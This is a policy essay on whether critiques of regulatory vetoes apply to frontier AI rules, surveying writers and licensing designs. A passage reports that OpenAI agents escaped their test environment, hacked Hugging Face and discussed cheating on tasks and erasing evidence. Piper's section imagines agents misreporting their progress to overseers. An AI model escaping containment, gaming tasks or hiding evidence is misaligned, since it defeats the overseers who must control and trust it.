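Both men object most to requiring approval before release. When Kevin Hassett suggested in May 2026 that models might have to be proven safe like drugs, Chilson's newsletter replied that new models often last only 10 to 15 months before others replace them. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that slow approval can kill people by withholding useful tools, that large companies cope with it better than start-ups, and that it may violate the constitutional protection of speech. But it accepts voluntary testing, common standards and early access for people who defend computer networks.

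A uniform delay would do less harm than the short life of a model suggests. If every model had to wait six months, people would always be using models six months behind the newest. They would miss six months of improvement, which might be a great deal, but not half of each model's useful life. An irregular delay is worse for the developer, because a competitor's model may come out first.

Opponents of licensing also fear that mild rules will become stricter. The James Madison Institute points to China, where a light registration duty for algorithms became a licensing system once regulators began to withhold approval. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly raised the same fear about voluntary American reviews in a phone call in May, and Trump called off the signing of an order about three hours before the ceremony. The American evidence so far is mixed. RAISE became weaker on its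 way into law, but Illinois added audits to the Californian model within a year, and Schiff's licensing bill followed a few months later.

The June export-control order needed no licensing law. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff, so the company disabled Fable and Mythos for all its customers, including Americans. Chilson and Thierer blame Anthropic for stoking fears about AI, but they condemned the order. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* asks Congress for a law with "clear standards and transparent procedures" and civilian control. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* says the system went from implausibly lax to incomprehensibly strict within weeks.

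Published standards and decision deadlines protect a developer from officials who dislike it, which complicates the case against procedure. Cato Institute (2026) warns that an agency with power over AI releases would probably punish politically disfavoured companies. Its analyst Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes that the prospect of a presidential veto will push the new Congress towards a light national law. So the free-market side is also asking Congress to legislate, and much of its disagreement with safety advocates is about whether the law should let officials delay a release.

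A ban leaves little room for compromise. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), by Thierer and a colleague, is an attack on the Sanders superintelligence bill, which provides for prison sentences of up to 20 years, an open-ended pause and a cabinet-level department of AI. In Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson also rejects the prediction of human extinction on which some advocates of a ban rely. He argues that language models only predict, while the parts of an AI agent that set goals and act are ordinary software that people can inspect. That description is out of date, because developers now train the models themselves to plan and carry out long tasks. Chilson does support "thoughtful governance" of cybersecurity, misuse and economic disruption.

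### The nuclear precedent

People who oppose AI licensing most often cite American nuclear power as a warning. According to From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress*, activists promised that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would provide sensible guardrails, but the Commission became a "de-facto ban" for 50 years.

The dates don't fit a simple version of this story. The Commission took over reactor licensing in 1975, but American utilities had already ordered the last reactors they would complete for decades in 1973. They cancelled every reactor they ordered in the rest of the 1970s, and then ordered none for about thirty years. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but that growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. High interest rates also made it expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for a decade.

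Regulation did make the nuclear plants still under construction much more expensive. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), compared American reactors that were unfinished when the 1979 Three Mile Island accident happened with those completed earlier. The unfinished reactors had a median cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept changing its requirements during construction, so crews had to tear out finished work and redo it. A utility that had borrowed $5 billion at 10 percent paid $500 million in interest for each extra year. The physicist Bernard Cohen, in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), estimated that tightening regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation.

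Later research attributes more of the cost increase to construction itself. Eash-Gates and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. The effects of regulation and construction are hard to separate, since stricter rules also require more supervisors and paperwork. But licensing evidently doesn't have to ruin an industry. South Korea licensed its reactors too, and Lovering and colleagues found that its costs fell as it built similar designs repeatedly.

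The Commission did license some new reactors, including two in Georgia and two in South Carolina in 2012. The Georgia pair opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at a cost of more than $30 billion. The South Carolina utilities abandoned theirs after spending about $9 billion. Companies in Texas and Florida obtained licences but never built their reactors, because cheap natural gas had made them unattractive. A defender of the "ban" theory can fairly answer that the Commission's requirements helped make nuclear power uncompetitive.

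The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island is the case that best fits the vetocracy critique. The local utility finished it in the 1980s for about $6 billion. A company then needed one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it, and Suffolk County refused to take part in evacuation planning. By the time the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted a full operating licence in 1989, the utility had agreed to give up the plant, which never went into commercial service. The opposition that mattered most came from the county and the state, after the money had been spent. Also in 1989, the Commission introduced a combined licence for construction and operation.

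A licensing law for AI could repeat this mistake if developers learned what requirements a model had to meet only after spending a fortune on training it. Announcing the tests in advance would help, but the dangers change so quickly that officials would sometimes have good reason to revise the tests. Revisions would usually cost less than they did for reactors, because a developer can retrain a model or restrict what it does without demolishing a building, and people can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

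Nuclear power is also a selective precedent. Sacks complained in August that Anthropic's chief executive wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. In aviation, for example, a manufacturer needs approval for a new airliner but can then sell hundreds of copies of the same design. American utilities, by contrast, built many of their reactors to different plans. A frontier model is more like the airliner in this respect, because a single approval could cover every copy.

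## What do leading abundance writers say about frontier AI?

Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, who wrote *Abundance*, sound more alarmed about AI than the free-market writers who apply the vetocracy critique to it. So do several bloggers and magazine writers associated with them. But alarm doesn't commit anyone to a particular rule, since a writer may think AI could kill everyone and still expect every bill before Congress to make matters worse.

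### Klein in 2023

Klein published his first long New York Times column on AI, "This Changes Everything", in March 2023. The same month, he interviewed the journalist Kelsey Piper and sounded sympathetic to slowing AI down to give society more time to notice and fix problems. Asked how to do this on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July, he answered that "We're going to slow you down" was not a winning political position. He would instead tell developers, "You need to achieve X before you can release a product".

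Klein's example of X was interpretability, the ability to explain why a model does what it does. He thought campaigners could win a political fight for a level of interpretability that no major model of the time could reach. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had put explainability in his outline for AI legislation even though experts had told him it might be impossible. Klein said he wanted it too. He conceded that this standard might be too hard to meet, and said that easier ones would also slow developers down.

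Taken literally, Klein's example is stricter than any American or European law on frontier AI now in force. A standard that nobody can yet meet is in effect a ban, although developers can end it by doing the research. Klein didn't specify who would judge whether a model had passed. If developers judged their own models, the rule would resemble California's SB 1047, and if officials did, it would be a form of licensing. He regarded the rule as ordinary product regulation. He pointed out that nobody may cut every corner to build a nuclear plant faster, but admitted that in the United States "you kind of can't build a nuclear power plant at all".

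Klein also wanted AI developers to bear more legal liability. A microwave's manufacturer is responsible if the microwave explodes because of bad workmanship, but not if someone hits a neighbour with it. Klein would similarly have made AI developers responsible for harm they could reasonably have predicted, prevented or tested for. A company would then need to show a court that it had tried hard to make its model misbehave before releasing it. He didn't believe the models of 2023 could give real help with a biological weapon, but he said that if they could, it would be negligent to release them while users could so easily get around their safeguards.

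Klein was less sure about audits and licences. He had talked to some of the auditors and doubted that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them. He also worried about "audit-washing", in which a model passes an audit and everyone wrongly assumes it is safe. He said he had gone back and forth on licensing. People who thought the labs were building a weapon found it reasonable, but others saw a lucrative software business that many companies should be able to enter. Google, Meta and Microsoft had the lawyers and lobbyists to get through a "huge regulatory gauntlet", and he expected Congress to balk at protecting their position. He was mostly predicting the politics, and he added that he wasn't saying the people who feared AI were wrong.

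He was most confident about building up the government. He wanted public bodies with high pay scales and perhaps 300 excellent AI experts, who could advise, regulate and audit. He also supported heavy public spending on safety research, though he disliked the popular label "Manhattan Project for AI safety" because he doubted the public saw a need for one. Such institutions would be useful even if they started with the wrong task, because the government could redirect them later.

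### Klein since *Abundance*

*Abundance*, published in March 2025, opens with an imagined 2050 in which AI has helped to shorten the working week and people share in the profits, but it contains little about regulating the companies that build AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2025), writing for the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government, complained in *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* that Klein and Thompson's version of abundance had always contained "a healthy dose of techno-optimism". That fairly describes the book's opening, but it is weaker evidence of their views on safety rules, since someone who expects a great deal from AI may also want the government to test it.

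Shortly before publication, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Klein how the federal government should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Cowen suggested starting with layoffs. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), Klein replied that the government first had to decide what it wanted the AI to do. If AI found many more promising drugs, for instance, they would overwhelm another part of the system. Researchers would need more test animals and human volunteers, and some agencies would need more staff.

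Klein favoured giving civil servants more authority, making it easier to hire and fire them, and bringing contracted work back into government. But he wanted to see the AI working before anyone lost a job to it. The conversation was about how government should use AI and absorb its discoveries. He didn't discuss rules for frontier developers, so the interview is weak evidence for either side of that dispute.

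He discussed regulation more fully that December in *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention. He said he took the risk of human extinction seriously, but that the most effective way to take it seriously was "not to focus on that particular risk". One reason he gave was that the more people use a chatbot to cheat on homework or tidy a desk, the less they believe that AI will kill them.

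Another reason was that he doubted the "fast takeoff" scenario, in which a system improves itself so quickly that it soon escapes all control, because he thought the world had too much friction for that. He thought it quite possible that people would hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, and discover within 20 to 40 years that nobody understood the systems running much of society.

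He also thought a society had to practise regulating technology. If legislators couldn't bring themselves to protect seven-year-olds from AI companions, he saw little point in imagining they would work out a policy on extinction risk. He compared beginning with easier problems to starting at the gym with hand weights instead of attempting a world record.

The first measures he listed were testing, oversight and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), so that society would at least know what AI systems can do and whether the labs are secure against spies. But he doubted that anyone would act on a warning. He said policymakers want AI to be fast, safe and American, but in practice they usually put beating China first. For products that children use, he wanted age checks and "pretty stringent accountability measures". He thought halting AI progress was neither plausible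 nor necessarily desirable.

He now put less emphasis than in 2023 on setting a demanding condition for release, and more on finding out what models can do. He didn't withdraw the earlier idea, and he still wanted companies to pass a test first for children's products. When the interviewer asked whether regulation might delay the abundance that AI companies promise, he said it was "absolutely a tension" and compared AI to fire, which can cook your dinner or kill you.

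In April 2026 Klein interviewed Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026) examined the multimillion-dollar effort to defeat him by a political committee that had received money from co-founders of both companies. The interview doesn't by itself mean that Klein endorses the act.

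Klein was gloomier in his column of 18 October 2026, "Would You Press This Button?", which Fondacaro (2026) summarizes in order to disagree with it in *Would I Press the AI Button?*. Klein imagines a button that would bring new cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery, but would also create a world that nobody understands or controls. He is troubled by the choice and thinks he might not press it. Klein's father is a mathematician, and OpenAI's systems had solved the central problems of his father's field in an afternoon. Drawing on Francis Fukuyama, who also coined "vetocracy", Klein argues that people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity, and that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity".

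Fondacaro replies that people have never controlled technology by understanding it personally. Patients don't know how an MRI machine works, and rely on regulation, licensing, liability and professional norms to keep it safe. He adds that experts can learn from a machine that outperforms them, and cites a study of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, whose decisions improved after superhuman Go programs appeared.

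The MRI comparison works only up to a point, because someone in the chain of institutions understands the machine, whereas Klein fears that nobody will understand advanced AI. Go players also find out within hours whether a new move won the game, while a government that hands a decision to an AI may wait years to learn whether it was a mistake. But Fondacaro identifies a gap between Klein's worry and any remedy. If the danger is that companies and governments will each hand over control to keep up with competitors, testing a model before its release won't stop them, because people may surrender too much control even to a model that passes every test.

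### The September resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". Thompson (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that the post had more than 100 million views within a day and that dozens of politicians around the world called for new AI safety rules.

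Coxon feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models that build better ones still, with people less and less involved. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on labs and countries to "pace" the frontier together and admit more outside observers.

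Franzen himself was unpersuaded. He worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill other people.

Coxon's resignation seems to have had more effect on when the abundance writers spoke, and how many people listened, than on what they believed. Piper published her call for regulation that morning, before the news came out. Thompson had been interviewing people in the field for weeks, and he finished a passage on the labs' strange behaviour about four hours before the Wall Street Journal reported the resignation.

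Matthew Yglesias, a political columnist, writes in Yglesias (2026), *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, that he at first thought little of Coxon's story, because he had known for years that the labs were full of people who thought their work might kill everyone. He then decided that he had misjudged it. Most people assume that anyone who really believed this would stop doing the work, so when a chief executive warns of catastrophe and keeps building, they suspect marketing or an attempt to get regulations that suit his company. Coxon did stop, as they would expect a frightened person to do.

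An earlier hack by AI systems probably alarmed these writers more than the resignation, which only showed what one researcher believes. OpenAI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, had worked together to break out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Thompson, Yglesias and Piper all mention the attack, and Thompson describes how the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, some of them about how to cheat on their tasks and erase the evidence.

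Klein predicted a similar sequence in his 2023 interview. He expected regulation to come after something went wrong in a fairly banal way, such as a huge scam or an infrastructure failure, and he advised safety advocates to have detailed proposals ready for legislators. So far he has been right about the attention and the proposals, but Congress has still not passed a law.

### What Thompson, Yglesias and Piper want

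Thompson writes about a contradiction between AI leaders' warnings and their work. Amodei has repeatedly urged a global pause, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has supported plans to slow down. In July more than 1,000 people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter warning that AI might start to advance too fast for people to understand or control, but most of them then went back to work on more powerful AI.

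Thompson imagines a future species reading these letters the way researchers read an AI agent's written reasoning. The species would see that the humans kept writing that they should not go on, but went on anyway. He thinks it would have to conclude that they were "delusional, misaligned" and convinced they had no choice.

He allows that the fears may reflect misconceptions about AI and China. His argument is a strong reason to doubt that the labs will restrain themselves. It supports outside restraint in general, but gives legislators no basis for choosing among an audit, a licence and an international agreement.

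Yglesias has followed AI safety since at least March 2021, when he had Piper on his podcast to make the case for caring about it. In the September essay, he asks sceptics to argue about the risk itself instead of mocking the people who worry about it, though he doesn't try to convert them. He thinks it is perfectly normal to suspect that a superior non-human intelligence would be dangerous. He accepts that it was eccentric to build a career on that suspicion ten years ago, but he thinks it is also eccentric to found the sort of company that succeeds against long odds, and many of the same people did both.

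Yglesias also explains why OpenAI's founders, including Altman and Elon Musk, promised openness. Google was well ahead in AI in 2015, and they feared that a dangerous technology would become the property of one profit-seeking company. He reports that safety advocates now mostly reject complete openness, and that safety includes testing a model privately before releasing it.

He wants to prevent "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement" through an ordered series of steps. Given that aim, what happens inside the labs matters as much as what they release, since a company could use an unreleased model to design the next one. He isn't sure that every worried employee should resign.

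Piper (2026), who writes for the liberal magazine The Argument, describes that process in more detail in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*. She says the labs intend to hand AI research over to AI, although one might expect them to supervise their next models more closely after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also reported that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

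In the future Piper imagines, researchers would increasingly read AI-written reports on experiments run by AI. She argues that there aren't enough people to watch so many agents, so the labs would have to trust the agents' own account of what they were doing. An AI would claim in a summary that two years of work had been finished in two weeks. Piper is convinced that the public would try to stop this if it understood the plan, and she wants the government to regulate the companies involved.

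A rule that applied only when a company released a model would miss much of what worries her. The SAFE AI Act would address more of her concerns because it would also cover models companies use only internally.

Piper and Klein differ mainly on how fast AI will advance. Klein's plan for governments to practise on smaller problems needs time. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that if AI took off almost vertically, policy would lag so far behind that people could do little but hope for the best. So if Piper is right about the next two years, Klein's reasoning implies that starting with smaller problems would leave governments far too weak to cope. If Klein is right about the pace, governments have time to learn, and there is less reason to begin with the strictest rules.

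### Hammond, Crawford and Smith

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, wrote the 2023 Politico article that called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. In his 2024 list "Ninety-five Theses on AI", he argued that a person could doubt most AI regulation and still favour oversight of the frontier labs. He supported using training compute, for the time being, to identify which developers should test their models and disclose the results.

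Hammond considers this a light approach because it leaves nearly everyone else alone. He thinks rules based on how people use AI often reach much further, though they may sound friendlier to business, and he gives the European Union's AI Act as an example. Few models exceed the Californian threshold, which supports his first point. However, compute is a rough measure of danger, and he recommended it only as a temporary one.

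Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to study and promote progress, argues in *Will AI kill us all?* that people have never been safe. Fire, famine, plague and war always threatened them, and sudden death was common at every age. Technology removed many of these dangers and added others, such as boiler explosions, car crashes and radiation. Crawford therefore counts better health and safety as part of progress, along with wealth. In a 2023 essay he called for "solutionism" on AI safety, which means admitting that the risks are real and working to solve them.

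That gives abundance writers a reason to value safety research and testing for their own sake, rather than see them as a burden on invention. It doesn't settle how much the law should require. Engineers also learned to build safer boilers partly by studying the ones that blew up, a method that would fail if the first disaster were irreversible.

Noah Smith, an economics blogger who has championed abundance, was at first the least worried of the group. In March 2023 he published an essay arguing that large language models would not destroy the human race. By early 2026 he had grown more concerned, above all that AI might help someone engineer a virus. This concern doesn't depend on Coxon's account of the danger, since such a virus would require a malicious person but not a self-improving machine.

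| Writer | View of the risk | Rule supported | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezra Klein | Serious, but more likely through gradual loss of control than sudden takeover | In 2023, a standard to meet before release and liability for foreseeable harm; in 2025, testing, oversight and strict rules for children's products | Regulation should make AI better, and societies learn to govern it by handling present harms |
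| Derek Thompson | Alarmed that labs keep building what they say they fear; asks whether the fears are justified | Unclear | The labs' warnings have not changed their conduct |
| Matthew Yglesias | Takes catastrophe seriously | An ordered series of steps to prevent a reckless sprint to self-improving AI | A superior non-human intelligence could be very dangerous |
| Kelsey Piper | High, and close | Regulation of the labs automating AI research | Too few people to supervise the AI doing the work |
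| Samuel Hammond | Serious enough to justify watching the frontier labs | Testing and disclosure above a compute threshold; public safety research | Reaches the few developers that matter and leaves the rest alone |
| Jason Crawford | Real but solvable | A general approach, more than a particular rule | Safety is part of progress |
| Noah Smith | Low in 2023, higher by 2026 | Unclear | AI could help someone make an engineered virus |

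## Do AI safety rules create the kind of veto the critique attacks?

Much of the legal reasoning behind the abundance agenda comes from the law professor Nicholas Bagley, who wants to free regulators from vetoes. *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019) argues that liberals have helped burden federal agencies with so many legal steps that the agencies struggle to protect the public. Ezra Klein and Jennifer Pahlka, who writes about government technology, embraced the argument, according to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Taken on its own, the argument supports the case for an AI regulator more than the case against one.

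### Bagley's case against procedure

Bagley starts by noting that Republicans who want less regulation keep proposing bills that add procedure. One of them, the Regulatory Accountability Act, would have required oral hearings with cross-examination before an agency could adopt its most important rules. Democrats mostly oppose these bills because the extra steps would stop agencies from regulating, yet they rarely conclude that removing existing steps would help agencies regulate. Bagley thinks this is because they believe procedure makes agencies legitimate and prevents capture by the industries the agencies oversee.

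The belief about legitimacy rests partly on a legal argument. The Constitution divides power among three branches, but agencies write rules, enforce them and judge disputes, so strict procedure is supposed to make up for the irregularity. Bagley answers that American agencies have combined these powers since the founding. If the combination were unconstitutional, a public comment period couldn't make it constitutional.

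Bagley also questions the common assumption that the public respects agencies for following careful procedures. His main counterexample is the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates without asking for public comments or getting White House approval. In a 2018 poll, 63 percent of Americans viewed it favourably and 19 percent unfavourably. The armed forces and the police are also exempt from most administrative procedure, and most Americans have confidence in them. These comparisons are suggestive at best, since people may admire the army for reasons that wouldn't apply to an office that tests AI models. But Bagley's claim is modest, as he accepts that some procedures help an agency's standing and objects only to assuming that they all do.

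On capture, Bagley points out that taking part in a procedure takes time and expertise, so the best-organized groups do it most. In a study of forty federal rules, businesses submitted nine times as many comments as public interest groups. In another, of ninety air-pollution rules, industry had 170 times as many contacts as public interest groups with the Environmental Protection Agency before it published its proposals. Bagley also counted 106 court cases in Washington from 2015 and 2016 that challenged federal rules. Regulated companies and their trade associations brought 66, and public interest groups took part in 30. These figures measure participation rather than influence, but the study of forty rules also found that agencies tended to change their rules to suit businesses and not other commenters.

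### How opponents stop a regulator

An agency that wants to adopt a rule usually has to publish a proposal, collect comments and answer them. Courts expect it to answer every important comment. Since the agency can't predict which ones a judge will consider important, it answers nearly all of them. Companies can exploit this by sending thousands of pages of technical material. If the final rule differs too much from the proposal, a court may strike it down.

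In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency and the Army Corps of Engineers proposed a new definition of the waters covered by the Clean Water Act. They asked whether to define nearby wetlands by a fixed distance. Most people who commented on this wanted a clear rule, and the agencies adopted one. A number of states promptly sued, arguing that the final rule departed too far from the proposal, although many of them had asked for the change. An appeals court suspended the rule nationwide. By the time Bagley wrote, conflicting court orders had left about half the states under the new rule and half under older ones.

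The White House can also stop a rule. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs must approve every significant proposal, final rule and guidance document. When Bagley wrote, about four dozen employees reviewed between 415 and 831 agency actions a year. An executive order limits each review to 90 days, but many take longer and some have taken years. A missed deadline doesn't count as approval, so the agency has to keep waiting.

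After that, opponents can go to court, where about one in three challenges to an agency's action succeeds on some ground. Bagley argues that the threat of a lawsuit does damage even if nobody sues, because agencies weaken their rules or spend their time making them easier to defend in court. An agency that does nothing faces much less legal risk. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars but set no deadline for a new decision, and the Bush administration left office without making one.

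### What follows for an AI regulator

Bagley's article lists AI, along with drones and driverless cars, among the new technologies whose risks a government biased towards inaction will handle too slowly. Suppose a new federal office had to write a testing standard for frontier models. The White House could take 90 days to review the proposal and another 90 to review the final version. A major rule must then wait 60 days to take effect, so that Congress has a chance to reject it. These steps could take 240 days even if everyone meets the deadlines, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. Developers could then sue. By then, the standard might describe models that people had already stopped using.

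Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives a reason to expect this problem in AI. As technology forces agencies to become more sophisticated, judges and legislators find them harder to understand and add procedure to compensate. The requirements accumulate without giving elected officials real control. An office that tested frontier models would be especially hard for a judge to follow. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, ask Congress to create a new expert agency instead of stretching laws written for other industries to cover AI. If Bagley is right, Congress should also exempt that agency from some of the usual procedures.

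None of this shows what the agency should require. With less procedure, it could adopt a foolish licensing rule as quickly as a sensible one, and Bagley's article gives no way to tell them apart. In April 2026, Kevin Frazier and Bagley discussed how the abundance agenda relates to AI policy in a live recording of the podcast *Scaling Laws* in Ann Arbor. That appearance doesn't commit Bagley to Frazier's presumption against AI procedures, and Bagley doesn't endorse or oppose any particular AI rule in his article.

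Cutting procedure can also leave a company with no protection. *The Captured Exception*, an essay critical of the June export-control order against Anthropic, describes the order as a one-page letter from the Commerce Secretary that arrived on a Friday evening without a hearing. Mechanick (2026) argues in *The first two eras of administrative procedure* that procedure gone wrong has both held back abundance and made autocracy easier. Bagley too says that legally required procedures have benefits, and he treats the right amount as a matter of balance. A reasonable balance for AI would require fewer steps to write general standards, but keep notice, written reasons and an appeal for a developer whose model the government wants to ban.

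### The zoning objection

The critique covers more than limits on government, so it can also apply to AI rules that bind private companies. Abundance writers attack zoning, which binds private builders, and Frazier extends that reasoning to AI developers. When a builder avoids a difficult city, no official has refused them, so the loss doesn't appear in any record.

Bagley compares the accumulation of agency procedures to the accumulation of regulations on industry, which complains that each regulation is tolerable but the total is not. He says politicians take this complaint far more seriously than the same problem inside government, but he doesn't say the complaint is wrong.

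Whether something is a veto depends on which project it stops. A developer's lawsuit is a veto to an office trying to issue a safety standard, but the standard itself may be a veto to the developer. If the lawsuit suspends the standard for a year, it obstructs the office and leaves developers free to release models during that year. A fair test for vetoes therefore has to apply to both government and private projects.

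### Six questions

The features that make zoning and environmental review obstructive suggest six questions to ask about any rule:

1. **Who can stop the project?** An official who answers to voters is different from a neighbour or a competitor.
2. **How many separate stops are there?** Even lenient reviewers can block most projects if there are enough of them.
3. **What happens if the reviewer is silent?** Either the project goes ahead or it waits.
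4. **Is there a deadline?** Without one, a reviewer can refuse a project by never deciding.
5. **What standard must a refusal meet?** "Unreasonable risk" gives an official more freedom than a published test with a passing score.
6. **Who can go to court?** The more people who can sue, the more people can cause delay.

The table applies them to the release of a new AI model. It describes typical versions of each rule, and an actual bill may combine several.

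| Question | Published safety plan | Outside audit | Mandatory testing without a veto | Licensing with a deadline | Licensing without a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | Nobody, once the plan is public | Nobody | Nobody, but a slow tester can delay it | The licensing office | The licensing office |
| How many stops? | None | None | None, but one wait | One or more | One or more |
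| If the reviewer is silent? | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release waits for the test, unless the law sets a time limit | Depends on the law's default | Release waits |
| Deadline? | The developer's own release date | Yearly, whatever the release date | Needed if officials run the tests | Yes | No |
| Standard for refusal? | No refusal possible | No refusal possible | No refusal possible | Set by the law or the office | The same, but officials can avoid applying it by not deciding |
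| Who can go to court? | Usually the attorney general, for penalties | Usually the attorney general, for penalties | Officials, if the developer skips the test | The developer, and others if the law allows | The developer, and others if the law allows |

A published safety plan barely resembles a veto, because the developer decides when to publish it. Such paperwork is a burden, and many small burdens can add up, as Frazier fears. But the damage in housing comes mainly from people who can block projects, and a safety plan doesn't give anyone that power.

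If officials run mandatory tests and the developer must wait for the results, the tests can work much like a veto, even if the officials have no formal power to refuse. Similarly, environmental review under NEPA forbids almost nothing, but a railway can't go ahead until the agency finishes its study. By contrast, a company that does its own testing, as the EU's AI Act allows, can hire more testers to finish sooner.

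Licensing does create a veto, but often only one, whereas a railway may need approval from many agencies and then have to survive a lawsuit from a neighbouring county. The number of vetoes could grow if several states each required a licence. A developer that wanted to sell nationwide would then have to meet the strictest state's requirements and wait for the slowest state's decision. This is a good argument for a single national licence, if licensing is required at all.

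Some bills put obstacles in the government's way. The earlier FRONTIER draft let the government stop a product only if a private verifier found it too dangerous, an attorney general went to court, and a judge agreed. If each acted against a truly dangerous model nine times in ten, independently of the others, the government would stop only 73 percent of such models. The odds improve because several attorneys general could bring the case, but someone worried about catastrophe could still fairly call this a vetocracy that protects developers.

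The standard for refusal is unclear in the informal American system. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) described the Trump administration's arrangements as de facto licensing under a framework that the administration had not released to the public. It was unclear even which models the framework covered. Developers can't prepare to meet a standard they haven't seen, and a judge would struggle to decide whether officials had applied it properly.

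### One review with two defaults

Suppose a law gives an office 90 days to review each frontier model. The office may refuse a model only if tests show that the model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and only the developer can challenge a refusal in court. These rules answer five of the six questions. The law still has to specify what happens if the office doesn't decide within 90 days.

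Under default approval, a developer that has heard nothing may release the model on day 90, while under default refusal it must wait until the office approves it.

| What the office does | Default approval | Default refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approves on day 60 | Release on day 60 | Release on day 60 |
| Refuses on day 60, with reasons | No release; the developer can sue | No release; the developer can sue |
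| Finds the model safe on day 120 | Release on day 90 | Release on day 120 |
| Finds the model dangerous on day 120 | The public has had it for 30 days | No release |
| Never decides | Release on day 90 | No release |

Whether the default is approval or refusal matters only when the office misses its deadline. If it decides 30 days late, default refusal keeps the public from using a safe model during that time, while default approval lets people use a dangerous one. If the developer has published the dangerous model's weights, nobody can take them back.

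Some invented numbers help to compare the two mistakes. Suppose a safe model is worth $10 million a day to the public, so a 30-day wait costs $300 million. If one in a hundred delayed models is dangerous, default refusal is better only if releasing a dangerous model would do more than about $30 billion of damage. If one in a thousand is dangerous, that threshold rises to about $300 billion. Thirty billion dollars is far above the $1 billion at which California's definition of a catastrophe begins, but well below the cost of a serious pandemic. The chance of danger also depends on why the office is late. It is higher if the testers are checking an alarming result, whereas a backlog is unrelated to the model's safety.

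The default also affects how people behave during the 90 days. With default approval, a developer has a reason to submit a confusing file and hope that time runs out, much as companies flood agencies with comments. The law can counter this by starting the clock only when the file is complete, but officials can then turn default approval into default refusal by repeatedly asking for more documents. With default refusal, officials can block a model by letting the deadline pass, without meeting the legal standard of showing that it helps with weapons.

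When the White House reviews a regulation, a missed deadline works as a refusal, so the 90-day limit does little for the agency waiting to issue it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal with the opposite default. Federal evaluators at CAISI would have to examine each model before release, but they couldn't block it, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. The institute points out that such a requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to keep up.

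A deadline has some value even with default refusal. Bagley explains that courts generally won't order an agency to act unless a statute sets a definite date. After day 90, the developer could therefore ask a judge to order a decision, though not necessarily an approval.

Congress could also combine the two. Silence could count as approval, but the office could extend the review once, by 30 days, if it named the test result that worried it. A backlog would not justify an extension. Alternatively, silence could allow the company to release the model through its own servers, which it can reverse, but not to publish the weights. Either version would make it harder for officials to block a model by doing nothing, and would leave more time for the cases that most need it.

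### Sunset clauses

Another worry is that a rule suited to the models of 2027 will stay in force after it stops making sense. Frazier recommends sunset clauses, which come in several kinds. The simplest ends the law automatically on a set date, and he thinks it works best for emergencies. Another kind sets a trial period, after which the legislature evaluates the law and votes on whether to keep it. For this kind, the drafters have to choose the evaluation criteria, the majority needed for renewal, and whether renewal starts another trial or makes the law permanent.

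Frazier admits that sunset clauses have often disappointed. Legislators may win over opponents by promising a serious review and then renew the law without one. A vague clause also leaves companies unsure how long a rule will last and how much to spend on complying with it. He suggests that legislators set objective criteria in advance and ask university law centres to evaluate the law.

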